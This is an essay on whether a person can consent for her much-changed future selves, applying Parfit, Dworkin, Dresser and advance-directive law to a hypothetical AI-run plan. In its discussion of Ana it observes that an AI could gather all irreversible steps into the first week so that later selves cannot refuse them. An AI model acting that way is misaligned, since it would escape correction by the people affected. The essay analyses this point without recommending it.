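# Consent and approval by future selves in plans carried out by AI

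## The question and the ideas it rests on

When a plan takes a long time to carry out, the people who live with its results may differ greatly from the people who agreed to it. The ethics of consent over time concerns whether someone can authorise what happens to the person she later becomes, whether that later person can accept or refuse the plan in her own right, and how much it counts if she is glad of it afterwards. Philosophers have dealt with parts of this problem in their work on personal identity, and doctors face it in advance directives, the instructions that patients write before they lose the capacity to decide. Artificial intelligence extends the problem, since an AI system could go on acting on someone's approval long after she had changed profoundly.

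Suppose an AI asks Ana, who is 40, to approve a long-term plan. Within ten years, a treatment will cure her of a disease and also change her temperament, say from restless to placid. In a hundred years, she will be an upload, a working emulation of her mind on a computer, and others will be able to copy her. In a thousand years, the person who results from these changes will have few of Ana's memories or aims. The plan will also create new people, some of them with parts of Ana's memories. Ana reads the plan, likes it and approves it. What her approval permits, and for how long, depends partly on how she is related to the people who come later.

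### Sameness, connectedness and continuity

Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. It is all-or-nothing, and it differs from close similarity. The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference with billiard balls in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995). Two white balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a white ball painted red is still the same ball. When people say after an accident that a woman "is no longer the same person", they mean that her character has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry points out that such a remark presupposes her survival. So if Ana's friends complain in year ten that the cure has made her a different person, that alone is no reason to think somebody else has taken her place. Perhaps a large enough change does weaken an old agreement, but that needs a separate argument.

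In *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls the mental links between a person at two times direct psychological connections. They hold between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and wherever a belief, a desire or a trait persists. Psychological connectedness is the holding of these connections, and it varies by degree, since there may be thousands of them between two times or only one. Parfit calls connectedness strong when there are enough connections, and he suggests that enough means at least half as many from each day to the next as almost any real person has. Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

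Continuity of memory can join two stages of a life that no direct memory links. In an example from Thomas Reid, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* entry retells, a boy steals fruit from an orchard. As a young officer he remembers the theft and captures an enemy standard. As an old general he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the theft. The general has no direct memory of the boy's life, but continuity of memory joins them through the officer. Continuity is transitive (if it joins A to B and B to C, it joins A to C), but strong connectedness is not. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares continuity to kinship. All of someone's relatives are, in one sense, equally her relatives, though a parent is much closer than a remote cousin.

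An example with invented numbers shows how Ana could keep continuity with her present self for a thousand years while losing almost all connectedness to it. Suppose that 5,000 direct connections join her today to herself tomorrow, that each has a one in ten thousand chance of lapsing on any given day, and that new memories and aims replace the connections that lapse. Each day then preserves about 99.99 per cent of the previous day's connections, far above the threshold of half, so the chain never breaks. But the expected number of *today's* connections that survive for *n* days is 5,000 × 0.9999ⁿ, which is roughly 3,470 after ten years, about 130 after a hundred, and far below one after a thousand.

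Real minds would not decay so evenly. The cure might remove many traits at once. It would break the chain if it wiped out more than half of a normal day's connections overnight, but a change of temperament that left memory and most beliefs alone probably would not. Memories that Ana often retold would last longer than average, so the person in year 1,000 might still have a few. The general result requires only small daily losses that nobody repairs.

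Much earlier, in *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagined beings in a situation close to hers, whose bodies last forever and never divide or merge, but whose memories, plans and traits fade over limited periods. They have some reason to call themselves immortal, but Parfit thought there was a better description, because when such a being said "I did that" about the remote past, its hearers could not infer that it remembered the deed or still had any of the same purposes. He proposed to keep "I" for the stretch of life with the strongest connections, to speak of "future selves" where some direct connections remain, and to use "descendant self" where continuity may be all that is left. In these terms, Ana at 50 is either simply Ana or a close future self, and the person in year 1,000 is little more than a descendant self. Parfit left the choice of words to the speaker, though the connections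 themselves are a matter of fact.

A *continuation* of Ana is a later person who is related to her in whatever way matters for survival, whether or not that person is numerically identical with her.

The people whom the plan creates do not continue Ana, even if they begin life with a few of her memories. In Parfit's case Venetian Memories, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember a fork of lightning striking a bell-tower in Venice, and Paul confirms that he saw it. Parfit says that Jane has an accurate quasi-memory, which is like a memory except that the original experience may have been somebody else's. She has not become Paul. Someone who begins life with a few of Ana's memories would likewise have some connections to her but would count as a *new person*. It is harder to say how many memories would make someone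 a continuation of Ana.

### Three accounts of identity

Philosophers disagree about what makes a later person numerically identical with an earlier one. On the biological account, which Eric Olson and David DeGrazia defend, each of us is a human organism, and Ana exists as long as the same biological life continues. She survives the cure, then, however much it changes her temperament. An upload is not an organism, so this account gives no reason to call it Ana, however faithful it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of this account can add that psychological relations may still be what matters ethically.

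On the psychological account, a later person is Ana if and only if that person is uniquely psychologically continuous with her and the continuity has the right kind of cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century accept some version of this account. The versions differ over which causes count. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes a persisting brain. Wider versions allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all, and could count the upload as Ana. Parfit explains that, on the narrow version, character can continue through a radical change that comes about normally, for instance through growing older, but not through one that is "radical and unwanted" and comes from tampering with the brain. If so, whether Ana wants her new temperament may affect whether her character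 continues, as well as whether anyone has wronged her.

Believers in a further fact hold that personal identity consists in more than continuity of body or mind. Some of them believe in souls. Others think that a person is nothing separate from her brain, body and experiences, but that her identity is still an additional fact. On most of these views, continuity is good evidence that Ana has survived but does not guarantee it. Most also imply that the question whether the person in year 1,000 is Ana has a yes-or-no answer, though perhaps nobody can find it out.

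### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

Parfit rejected the further fact and also argued that people attach the wrong importance to identity. One of his arguments, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, considers a range of imaginary operations in which surgeons replace none of a patient's cells, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of them, or all of them with exact duplicates. If the patient survives when no cells are replaced, and only a replica wakes when all of them are, then either a few cells somewhere in between make the difference between life and death, or in some cases the question "Will that be me?" has no answer. Parfit found such a sharp border hard to believe, and nobody could locate it, because every resulting patient would feel sure of having survived.

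Parfit called this kind of question empty. Suppose a club lapses and some of its members start meeting again years later under the old name and rules. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, someone who knows who met, when and under what rules is not missing anything. But whether to care specially about the patient who wakes up does not seem to be an empty question. Jared Moore and David Gottlieb reason in their Stanford course notes (*Can you be selfish without a self?*) that if a question about identity can lack an answer where concern seems to need one, concern must rest on something else. Parfit reached the same conclusion from fission, the case in which two later people continue one person at once.

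He claimed that what does matter is Relation R, meaning psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with any cause. He did not say how much weight each should have. This matters little for most lives, because the two relations roughly go together, but for Ana it is almost the whole difficulty. Her relation to the person in year 1,000 contains nearly everything that matters in ordinary survival if continuity has most of the weight, but almost nothing if connectedness does.

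Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks have both disputed the claim and defended the importance of identity. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, ask why a theory of rational concern should have to cover science fiction if the self is a biological reality that persists through realistic life events. That is a fair reply for ordinary lives, but it helps less with Ana, whose plan consists largely of science-fiction events. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, raises a doubt that is more important here, about the step from self-concern to moral theory. Consent belongs to morality. Even if Ana has good reason to care less about the person in year 1,000, Parfit's argument about concern does not rule out that rights, and the power to waive them, belong to one and the same person for as long as she exists.

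### Consent, approval and when they come

Consent is an act by which someone with a right permits what would otherwise wrong her. Approval is a favourable judgement of a plan or outcome, and it need not permit anything. Ana's neighbour may approve of the cure, but her approval does not permit a surgeon to operate. Ana may consent to the cure while suspecting that it is a mistake. A person's *standing* is whether, and how far, her approval counts in deciding on a plan, and the neighbour has little or none.

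The judgements also differ in timing. Ana at 40 judges the plan before any of it has happened, the upload judges it while it is under way, and the person in year 1,000 looks back on nearly all of it. *Subsequent approval* is approval given after an event by a person whom the event affected or produced. The same judgement can cover both past and future events. When the upload says in year 100 that all is well, she approves the cure after the event and the next nine centuries in advance. Consent is less flexible than approval, since permission normally has to come before the act it permits. A person can forgive or endorse an act that is over, but it is doubtful that she can still permit it.

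Three questions about Ana's yes are easy to run together.

*May the present person bind the later one?* If Ana can bind the upload, the AI may proceed even when the upload objects. That is a much stronger power than giving permission that can later be withdrawn, as Ana does whenever she books an appointment.

*May the later person veto what the earlier one agreed to?* Suppose a patient agrees to have a tooth operation next week and then changes his mind. His original consent was valid, but doctors must follow his latest wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the opposite rule would amount to forced treatment. So proving that Ana had every right to agree would not settle whether the upload has the right to stop the plan. Even if the upload has no veto, Ana's consent may not decide the matter. If the upload lacks a veto because a fault has left her unable to decide, someone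 must decide for her, and Ana's earlier consent might then serve only as evidence of what she would want.

*Does later approval justify what was done earlier?* Suppose the AI had cured Ana in her sleep without asking, and that at 50 she is delighted. Her delight is some evidence that the cure was good for her, but it does not show that the AI did her no wrong by acting without permission. Regret can mislead too, because a person may bitterly regret an operation to which she validly agreed. A later judgement also differs from a veto, because the upload can refuse to let anyone copy her but can no longer refuse the cure of ninety years before. A further problem is that the treatment helped to form the temperament with which she now judges it.

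### Why AI makes the question practical

Parfit remarked that the rival criteria of identity agree about the lives of most actual people, and would start to disagree only if, for example, people began to travel in machines that destroyed and rebuilt them. Hospitals therefore don't need a theory of identity for most operations. On any of these criteria, the patient who wakes up is the patient who signed the consent form, and a few weeks have hardly weakened the connections between them. If an AI could carry out Ana's plan, the criteria would no longer agree. The AI could still be acting on her consent when nobody remembered giving it. It would also be changing the values by which later people judge its work, which an ordinary trustee or executor can seldom do.

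Copying raises the question of how many people there are to ask. Software is already copied routinely. Moore and Gottlieb cite advice from the AI company Anthropic that programmers should have one instance of its model Claude write code and another check it. The two instances differ only in the text each receives, and Moore and Gottlieb ask whether they are two agents. If two copies of Ana were running, the answer to the same question about them would decide whether the AI needs one approval or two.

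Four positions apply to Ana's case. The first is that a person may decide for her whole life, so Ana's considered choice at 40 governs what happens to her later, even if she no longer cares about her reasons for it. The second is that her authority over her later selves weakens as her psychological connections to them weaken. The third is that the later self has the last word, since she has to live with the result, and may reject what Ana agreed to. The fourth, from work on aligning AI with human wishes, is that the AI should leave large decisions to later or wiser versions of the people concerned, or follow its best estimate of what they would choose.

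## The view that a person may decide for her whole life

People make decisions that their later selves have to live with, such as marrying or taking out a thirty-year mortgage. Wrigley's *Consent for others* describes the usual justification, which philosophers call the extension view. On this view, Ana's authority over her own life covers the coming decades because they are part of it. A decision she makes now about a time when she can no longer decide would have the same moral force as a decision about this afternoon. Most of the debate about this view concerns dementia, because a patient who seems content may give no sign of wanting what her earlier advance directive asks for.

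### Dworkin's argument from precedent autonomy

The best-known case is Margo, a woman with advanced dementia who gazed happily at the same magazines for hours and ate heartily (Shelton and Geppert, 2024, *Advance directives in dementia care*). Andrew Firlik, a medical student who spent time with her, called her one of the happiest people he had known. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up her story in *Life's Dominion* (1993). According to Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, he asked readers to imagine that Margo, years earlier, had signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she became demented. Dworkin thought that if she then caught pneumonia, her doctors should follow the directive and withhold antibiotics, even though the drugs would easily cure her.

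Dworkin (1986) had already set out the main argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. He begins by asking why anyone should respect a choice that seems bad for the person who makes it. He rejects the "evidentiary" answer, that people usually know their own interests best, because people also have a right to make choices that they don't think are in their interests. A smoker may keep smoking although he believes he ought to stop, and a patient may refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it.

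Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view, which holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions and sense of character. The right to autonomy therefore depends on a general capacity to see particular decisions in the context of a whole life. Someone who is too confused to manage complicated business affairs may still have this capacity, but someone with severe dementia does not. She still has a right to have others act in her best interests, but she no longer has a right to decide against those interests.

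Margo did have the capacity when she signed, and whether to go on living with dementia is a question about her life as a whole. Dworkin calls the right to settle such questions in advance *precedent autonomy*. He tests whether autonomy protects only present wishes with the case of a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a document telling doctors not to give him blood even if he begs for it. After an accident, he begs for a transfusion.

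Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, and he considers two explanations. Perhaps the document was only evidence of what the man would want, and his plea is better evidence. Or perhaps the document had authority of its own, and the plea cancels it by exercising the same right again. To decide between them, Dworkin supposes that the accident has also deranged the man, and that everyone is confident he will recover and be appalled if he has received blood. If the document were only evidence, the doctors should still give him the blood, since he plainly wants it. Dworkin believes this would violate the man's autonomy. On his view, then, the document has authority, and only a decision by someone with the required capacity can cancel it.

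Dworkin argues that this verdict depends on the man's lack of capacity and not only on his expected regret. In another variation, the man is sane when he begs but will certainly be appalled tomorrow, and Dworkin thinks the doctors should do as he asks.

Under Dworkin's principle, a competent decision about later treatment governs even against the patient's desires at the time of treatment, unless she changed her mind while she was still in charge of her life. She must have actually made the decision, and made it with her present circumstances in mind. Her family's belief that she would have refused antibiotics may help to show what is good for her, but it is not an exercise of her autonomy. Dworkin accepts that the principle is harsh. If a patient with dementia pleads for life-prolonging treatment that she once refused in writing, respect for her autonomy requires her doctors to deny it.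 They may be unable to bring themselves to do so, or may have other good reasons to treat her, but treating her would still violate her autonomy.

In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin added an argument about what is good for Margo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. *Experiential interests* are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. They end when the enjoyment does, so giving an adult the dolls she wanted as a child does not benefit her. *Critical interests* are interests in the success of what a person values, whether or not she experiences it. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, so it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake after he dies. On Dworkin's account, Margo's interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia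 is also critical, and it is still among her most important interests even though she can no longer understand it.

That gives her doctors a reason to follow the directive, but they may have a stronger reason not to. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the entry, argues that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well, whereas Margo's interest in survival is vital and she has it now.

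### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch courts have considered an even harder case, in which a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease in 2016. The woman had asked for euthanasia in a written directive, but in the later version she wrote that she would choose the time herself, and by 2016 she could no longer do so. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When she moved to get up during the procedure, family members held her down.

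A court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court held that doctors may act on an earlier written request when advanced dementia has left the patient unable to form or express a wish. The doctors must still meet the other requirements of the euthanasia law, which include unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The court added that a patient's behaviour or remarks can be a reason not to proceed if they show that her condition is not the one she had in mind.

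The Dutch ruling gives a patient's past decision authority over her later treatment, as Dworkin wanted, but less than his argument would. His argument applies even if Margo is not suffering. Under the ruling, a doctor could not end the life of someone as contented as she is, whatever she had written earlier, although refusing antibiotics is legally different from asking for a lethal injection.

Wijsbek (2022) observes in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that the verdict provisionally ended the legal debate but not the public one. Three philosophical questions remain: whether the patient is still the person who wrote the directive, whether that person could foresee what dementia would be like for her, and whether she had the authority to decide against the will of the patient she became.

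### Dresser's objections

Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor and Dworkin's best-known critic, argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life.

One of her reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1986 article, is that decisions about treatment look forward. Margo's doctors can affect only the rest of her life. It may be sad that her old wishes went unfulfilled, but nothing the doctors do now can change the past. Dworkin replies with the example of the sailor's boat. His reply seems right as far as it goes, because people often honour the wishes of the dead and don't think it pointless. It shows that Margo's old interests still count, but not that they count for more than her present ones. The boat is an easy case because it has no interests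 of its own.

Another objection is that people who write directives "may not envision how they would experience their lives with dementia", as Dresser puts it in a University of Virginia School of Law article. She also complains that many directives are too short to give specific guidance. A defender of Dworkin can reply that Margo was not predicting how she would feel. Dworkin concedes that people are poor judges of what their interests would be in conditions they have never experienced, but he treats this as a problem only for the evidentiary view. If Margo thought that dementia would spoil the story of her life however pleasant it was, learning that she would be content would not have changed her mind. But if she signed because she imagined years of terror, her decision rested on a mistake. A doctor who has only a few lines of text may not be able to tell which reason she had.

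Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also appeals to the duty to protect people living with disabilities, and concludes that there should be limits on what directives can control. Dworkin's argument is compatible with this, since he allows that there may be good reasons to treat a patient against her directive and denies only that autonomy is one of them. Dworkin and his supporters can therefore accept much of what Dresser wants in practice, but only if they admit that precedent autonomy does not always take priority.

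Dresser's most radical objection is that dementia might break psychological continuity so badly that the patient becomes a different person, in which case the earlier person's wishes cannot decide what happens to the later one. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he admitted that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he was wrong.

### Authority without identity

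Other philosophers have argued that a directive could keep its authority even if the person who wrote it no longer existed. In *Deciding for Others* (1990), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock compared a patient with severe dementia to a corpse. People may decide what happens to their dead bodies, and Buchanan and Brock thought people also have something like a property right over a living successor who is no longer a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is controversial when the successor is conscious.

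In *Authority Without Identity*, Persad (2019) instead proposes that the earlier individual acquired rights over her body by living in it, and that some of these rights outlast her and can override the claims of whoever lives in it now. He explains in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body* (2019) that the idea came from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a violinist can stay alive only by using another person's body. Thomson argues that the violinist's right to life doesn't entitle him to use it. Persad reasons that if dementia produces a new individual, that individual also depends on a body to which someone else has a prior claim.

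The analogy is imperfect because the person in Thomson's example still needs her body, while the person who wrote the directive no longer needs hers. *Some notes on the nature and limits of posthumous rights* (2020) raises another difficulty. If rights over our bodies are basically rights over ourselves as persons, they seem to give us no say over a living body that no longer supports a person. Persad claims less than his premises might suggest. He would give the earlier wishes great weight, especially where they do not conflict with the later individual's crucial interests. That might settle a dispute over religiously prescribed food, but Margo's interest in antibiotics is about as crucial as an interest can be.

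Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, compares advance decisions to contracts. A doctor offers care, the patient accepts it on terms that include the advance decision, and each side gets something. Wills and life insurance policies take effect after death, and nobody thinks that death cancels them, although it is the most complete psychological break possible. This suggests that dementia should not cancel a directive either. Dowie answers the objection that the later patient never accepted the terms by arguing that the patient who negotiated them had capacity, and that they apply to the later patient because she has the same social and legal identity, which depends partly on her body.

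This explains well why Margo's doctors owe something to the woman who signed, but less well why the later patient should bear the burden. Life insurance gives its beneficiary money, as Dowie acknowledges, and a will hands out property. Neither allows anyone to treat a third person in a way that would otherwise wrong her. If Margo with dementia were a different person from the woman who signed, that woman's contract with a doctor could not waive Margo's rights. So the argument depends mostly on the claim that she is still the same person for social and legal purposes.

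### Ulysses contracts and the bipolar survey

In Homer's story, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begs for release, so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks. In a *Ulysses contract*, a person asks others to overrule her later. In psychiatry, this is usually a self-binding directive, in which a patient instructs clinicians to treat her during a future episode of severe illness even if she refuses.

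*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of people who might use such directives. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017, and the final sample was 932 people with a self-reported clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder. One question was whether it is a good idea for people to state that they want their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932, 719 (77 per cent) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 120 (13 per cent) were neutral and 90 (10 per cent) were against.

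The researchers then studied the 565 people who gave a usable explanation, of whom 463 (82 per cent) were in favour. The lower figure of 77 per cent is the better measure of support, because most of the neutral respondents gave no explanation and so were left out of the smaller group.

Among the 463 supporters, 411 (89 per cent) said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment in time (13 per cent), or others, such as empowerment (8 per cent). One supporter, who already allowed staff to detain her if necessary, wrote: "It gives back the power to me." About half of the 65 opponents worried about logistics, for example that a plan could go out of date. Two-fifths said that their thinking when ill is valid, and the same proportion said that overruling them would infringe their rights or show them too little respect. One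 opponent described being happy and productive when manic, and did not want to go to hospital for it.

The survey has weaknesses. Only 5.61 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it, even counting carers, and the question began with a statement that some people think the idea is a good one. But the respondents knew the subject well. Of the 565 who explained their answers, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 per cent had been detained involuntarily. Many could compare their judgement when well and when unwell, which Margo could not do when she signed.

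They also supported only a fairly narrow kind of directive. Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents, on either side, seemed to assume that clinicians would use such a directive only when illness had impaired the patient's capacity to decide. Gergel and colleagues consider a directive that applies whether or not she has capacity the most controversial version. Later work keeps to the narrower kind. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (2023), Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues reviewed the reasons for and against in 50 articles. They called for pilot schemes that assess the patient's capacity and include independent review, according to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*.

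### Whether the argument covers Ana

Every case so far involves someone who has lost capacities, whereas Ana's plan is meant to preserve or improve hers. At 50 she will be free of her disease and at least as able to run her life as she was at 40, and the upload may reason better than she did at either age. If she is competent and objects to the next stage of the plan, Dworkin's principle does not allow the AI to overrule her. Like the plea of the sane Jehovah's Witness who begs for blood, her objection is a new exercise of autonomy that cancels what she said at 40.

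The usual reasons for putting the earlier self in charge also count against Ana at 40. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic thought is that the earlier self's superior capacities give her standing to govern the later self. Jeff McMahan adds that the earlier self's interests belong to the longer and more substantial part of the life. But Ana's plan runs for a thousand years after she signs, so the part of her life before it would be less than 4 per cent of the whole. Critics of Dworkin have proposed lower thresholds for authority, such as being able to value things (Jaworska) or to exercise a will (Seana Shiffrin). Unless something goes wrong with the plan, all of Ana's continuations will meet these thresholds.

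Dworkin suggests that a patient may have lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices are "radically discontinuous with the values of his previous life". A defender of binding authority could argue that this describes placid Ana. But Dworkin qualifies the suggestion with "perhaps", and he is discussing dementia. If it applied to people who can reason and run their lives, anyone who underwent a religious conversion would lose the right to decide for herself. The integrity view gives Ana authority because she can judge her life as a whole and direct it accordingly, and the upload can do that too.

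The defences that do not rely on identity are no stronger. A claim based on having lived in a body first gives Ana no authority over an upload, which does not live in her body. Dowie says there might be grounds to void an advance decision if the person's mind moved to a new body and lost its continuity, and the decision had not provided for this. Ana's plan does provide for uploading, so that ground may not apply. But Dowie also holds that the most recent self with capacity takes priority over all earlier ones, because she has the latest information and is the one who would suffer. A Ulysses contract would not help much either, because the people in the bipolar survey asked others to overrule them when they were ill, while Ana would be asking an AI to overrule someone who is well.

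Even so, Ana at 40 keeps a good deal of authority, most importantly over what the AI does straight away. Dworkin would have doctors give blood to the sane man who begs for it, even though he will be appalled tomorrow. By the same reasoning, if Ana understands the cure and wants it now, the likelihood that she will regret it at 50 does not invalidate her consent. She may authorise changes whose effects will last for the rest of her life. But on Dworkin's argument, she cannot give the AI permission at 40 to start something in year 100 over the competent objection of the upload. An AI could therefore claim her consent for every irreversible step if it carried them all out in the first week, but if it spread the same steps over a century, later people could refuse them.

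Ana's instructions also matter if a later self temporarily cannot decide. Suppose a fault leaves the upload confused for a month, and she demands that the AI delete her. This is close to the case of the deranged Jehovah's Witness, and the AI should follow the most recent competent decision that covers the situation, if there is one. Anything the upload wrote about such a situation in year 99 would therefore replace what Ana wrote at 40.

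It is harder to know what to do when a later self is competent but has never considered the matter, perhaps because she has forgotten the plan. Under Dworkin's principle, a past decision stands unless its author changed her mind, which would seem to let the AI carry on. But he designed the principle for patients who can no longer be consulted, and the AI could ask her. When a person's selves are still continuous but no longer connected, Dowie recommends making sure that a decision is current. The need is greater for Ana because precedent autonomy requires a person to have considered the circumstances when she decided, and at 40 Ana can hardly have considered those of year 1,000.

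## The view that authority weakens as the person changes

On Dworkin's principle, a competent decision has the same force whether it concerns next month or the distant future. But if Ana can be more or less closely tied to her later selves, she may also have more or less authority over them. Parfit argued for something like this in *Later selves and moral principles*, although his examples were crimes and promises, and he did not discuss consent to treatment.

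### Crimes and promises

Parfit calls the belief that personal identity is a further fact, beyond continuities of body and mind, the Simple View. On his own Complex View, identity consists only in those continuities, which hold to different degrees. He assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible that the fact matters less, and in extreme cases that it does not matter at all. Most people already reason this way about their families, thinking that they owe more to a sister than to a cousin, and perhaps nothing special to a very remote relative.

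Suppose a court convicts a man decades after his crime, when few connections join him to the person who committed it. Parfit suggests that the man may deserve less punishment, and perhaps none if the connections are very weak. He compares the man to a sane accomplice, who deserves punishment according to how far he was involved. A change of character seems more relevant to what the man deserves than merely forgetting the crime, which does not seem to be enough. The court still has some reasons to detain him. Whether he needs reform or is dangerous depends on what he is like now, and detaining him may deter other people if potential criminals care about their distant futures.

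If someone who made a promise is now only weakly connected to her earlier self, it is more plausible that the promise no longer binds her. She cannot easily prevent this by promising on behalf of all her later selves, because she arguably has the power to bind only her present self. Changes in the person who received the promise are less of a problem. Anyone can promise one person to help another, so "I shall help you, and all your later selves" is a valid promise. If the company that runs the AI promised Ana at 40 to look after all her continuations, that promise could therefore bind the company for a thousand years, even though Ana's own promise to go along with the plan might stop being binding within a hundred.

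Parfit says only that such claims are more plausible on the Complex View than on the Simple View, not that the Complex View entails them. Someone could accept the Complex View and still hold that later selves inherit commitments, as some people think children inherit those of their parents. Parfit also thinks that his argument applies less strongly to commitments than to desert, perhaps because promising is a conventional practice.

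English law seems to support him on that point. In *Advance Refusals and the Personal Identity Objection*, Pattinson imagines a man called Evan who loses his memories and much of his personality in a brain injury and afterwards lives as a woman called Eve. Eve still has Evan's debts and property and is still responsible for his crimes. Lenders could hardly do business without this rule, so it is poor evidence about what matters in identity. But a society that needs commitments to last can evidently keep them in force through almost any psychological change.

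### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document. When she reminds him of her promise, he says that he releases her from it.

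Ordinarily the landowner could release his wife from her promise. Most people believe that whoever receives a promise can waive it, whatever it was about, as long as he is in his right mind. There are exceptions, as when a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, but Parfit explains them by the way addiction clouds judgement. The middle-aged landowner's judgement is not clouded. If his wife still believes he cannot release her, it must be because she thinks he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. On that view, she made her promise to the young man, and nobody can now release her from it, because only he could have done so and he no longer exists. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people.

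Treating the young man and his later self as different people seems to give the young man more authority, since no one can now cancel his wishes. But it also weakens his position, because a promise to one person does not permit the promiser to wrong another. The young man was to receive the land only after several years, and by then he might already have become the later self. As his wife comes to see the two as more distinct, her loyalty to the young man may grow, but it becomes harder to see what right he had to dispose of the other man's inheritance.

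Ana could put an AI in the wife's position by telling it to ignore anyone who no longer shares her present aims. If the AI agreed, it might have an obligation to Ana at 40 that the upload could not release it from. But that obligation would not permit the AI to do things to the upload that would otherwise wrong her.

### Buchanan's answer for advance directives

The same reasoning threatens advance directives, because it supports Dresser's objection that dementia may replace the patient with a different person. *Descendants and Advance Directives* notes that Allen Buchanan calls this the "slavery argument" and David DeGrazia calls it the "someone-else problem". Buchanan observed that the process that makes a patient incompetent, and so brings her directive into force, may also destroy the conditions for her to remain the same person.

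Buchanan's own answer, in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988), depends on how much continuity identity requires. He and Dan Brock favoured a low threshold, so a patient who has forgotten a great deal is still the person who signed, and her directive applies to her. Damage severe enough to take her below the threshold will usually have destroyed the capacities that make someone a person at all, such as being able to think of herself as existing over time or to act for reasons. There is then no second person for the directive to subjugate, and the interests that survive from the earlier person can determine what happens. The objection succeeds only if continuity has failed and a person still remains.

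Pattinson tests this on imaginary patients. Bob is in a permanent vegetative state and had refused antibiotics in advance for this situation. Buchanan would follow the refusal. Dresser would probably withhold the drugs too, but only because they can no longer do Bob any good. Cuc, whom Pattinson bases loosely on Margo, has dementia. She paints the same picture every day, seems extremely happy and can still make simple decisions. Pattinson thinks Buchanan would join Dresser in treating her, because she is a person but is no longer continuous with the woman who refused treatment. But if the threshold for continuity is low enough, the memories and habits Cuc still has might make her the same person, and then her refusal would stand.

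Buchanan's threshold protects most directives, but it determines only whether a directive applies, which doesn't help with a patient who is well above the threshold yet greatly changed. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that authority itself weakens as the "prudential unity relations" weaken. These are the relations that give someone reason to care about her own future. The argument is directed at Jeff McMahan, who holds that these relations come in degrees and seems to agree with Dworkin about Margo. If weaker relations make the earlier part of a patient's life count for less in deciding what would be good for her now, they should also reduce the authority of the directive she wrote then.

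### Why connectedness might matter to choice

A defender of Dworkin can ask why authority should depend on connectedness at all, since people don't lose other rights by changing. White (2020), in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, answers by considering why people value making their own choices. She takes three reasons from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Choosing has *instrumental* value when the chooser is the best judge of what will suit her, as when she orders her own meal in a restaurant. It has *representative* value when the choice expresses something about her, as when she picks a present for her husband even though a friend has better taste. It has *symbolic* value because other adults make such choices for themselves, so it would be demeaning for someone else to make hers.

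The instrumental value of a long-term decision depends on whether the chooser has special insight into the person who will live with it. If her tastes and values change drastically, she may be no better placed to choose for that person than somebody else, just as a diner who cannot read the menu may do better to let a friend order. The choice also loses representative value, because a later self who has rejected the values it expressed will probably regret it. White points out that standard accounts of competence already partly allow for this, since under them doctors should check whether the beliefs and values behind a high-stakes decision are lasting.

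Her argument does not rely on Parfit's theory of identity. Even a philosopher who believes that Ana is her body, and so stays the same person for as long as it lives, has no reason to expect Ana at 40 to know what a much-altered Ana will enjoy. This makes the argument harder to reject than the claim that a directive concerns somebody else. But connectedness is not the only source of insight. Before the cure, restless Ana could ask people who have already had it what a placid life is like. A loss of connectedness is therefore a reason to doubt that she is the best judge, but not proof that she isn't.

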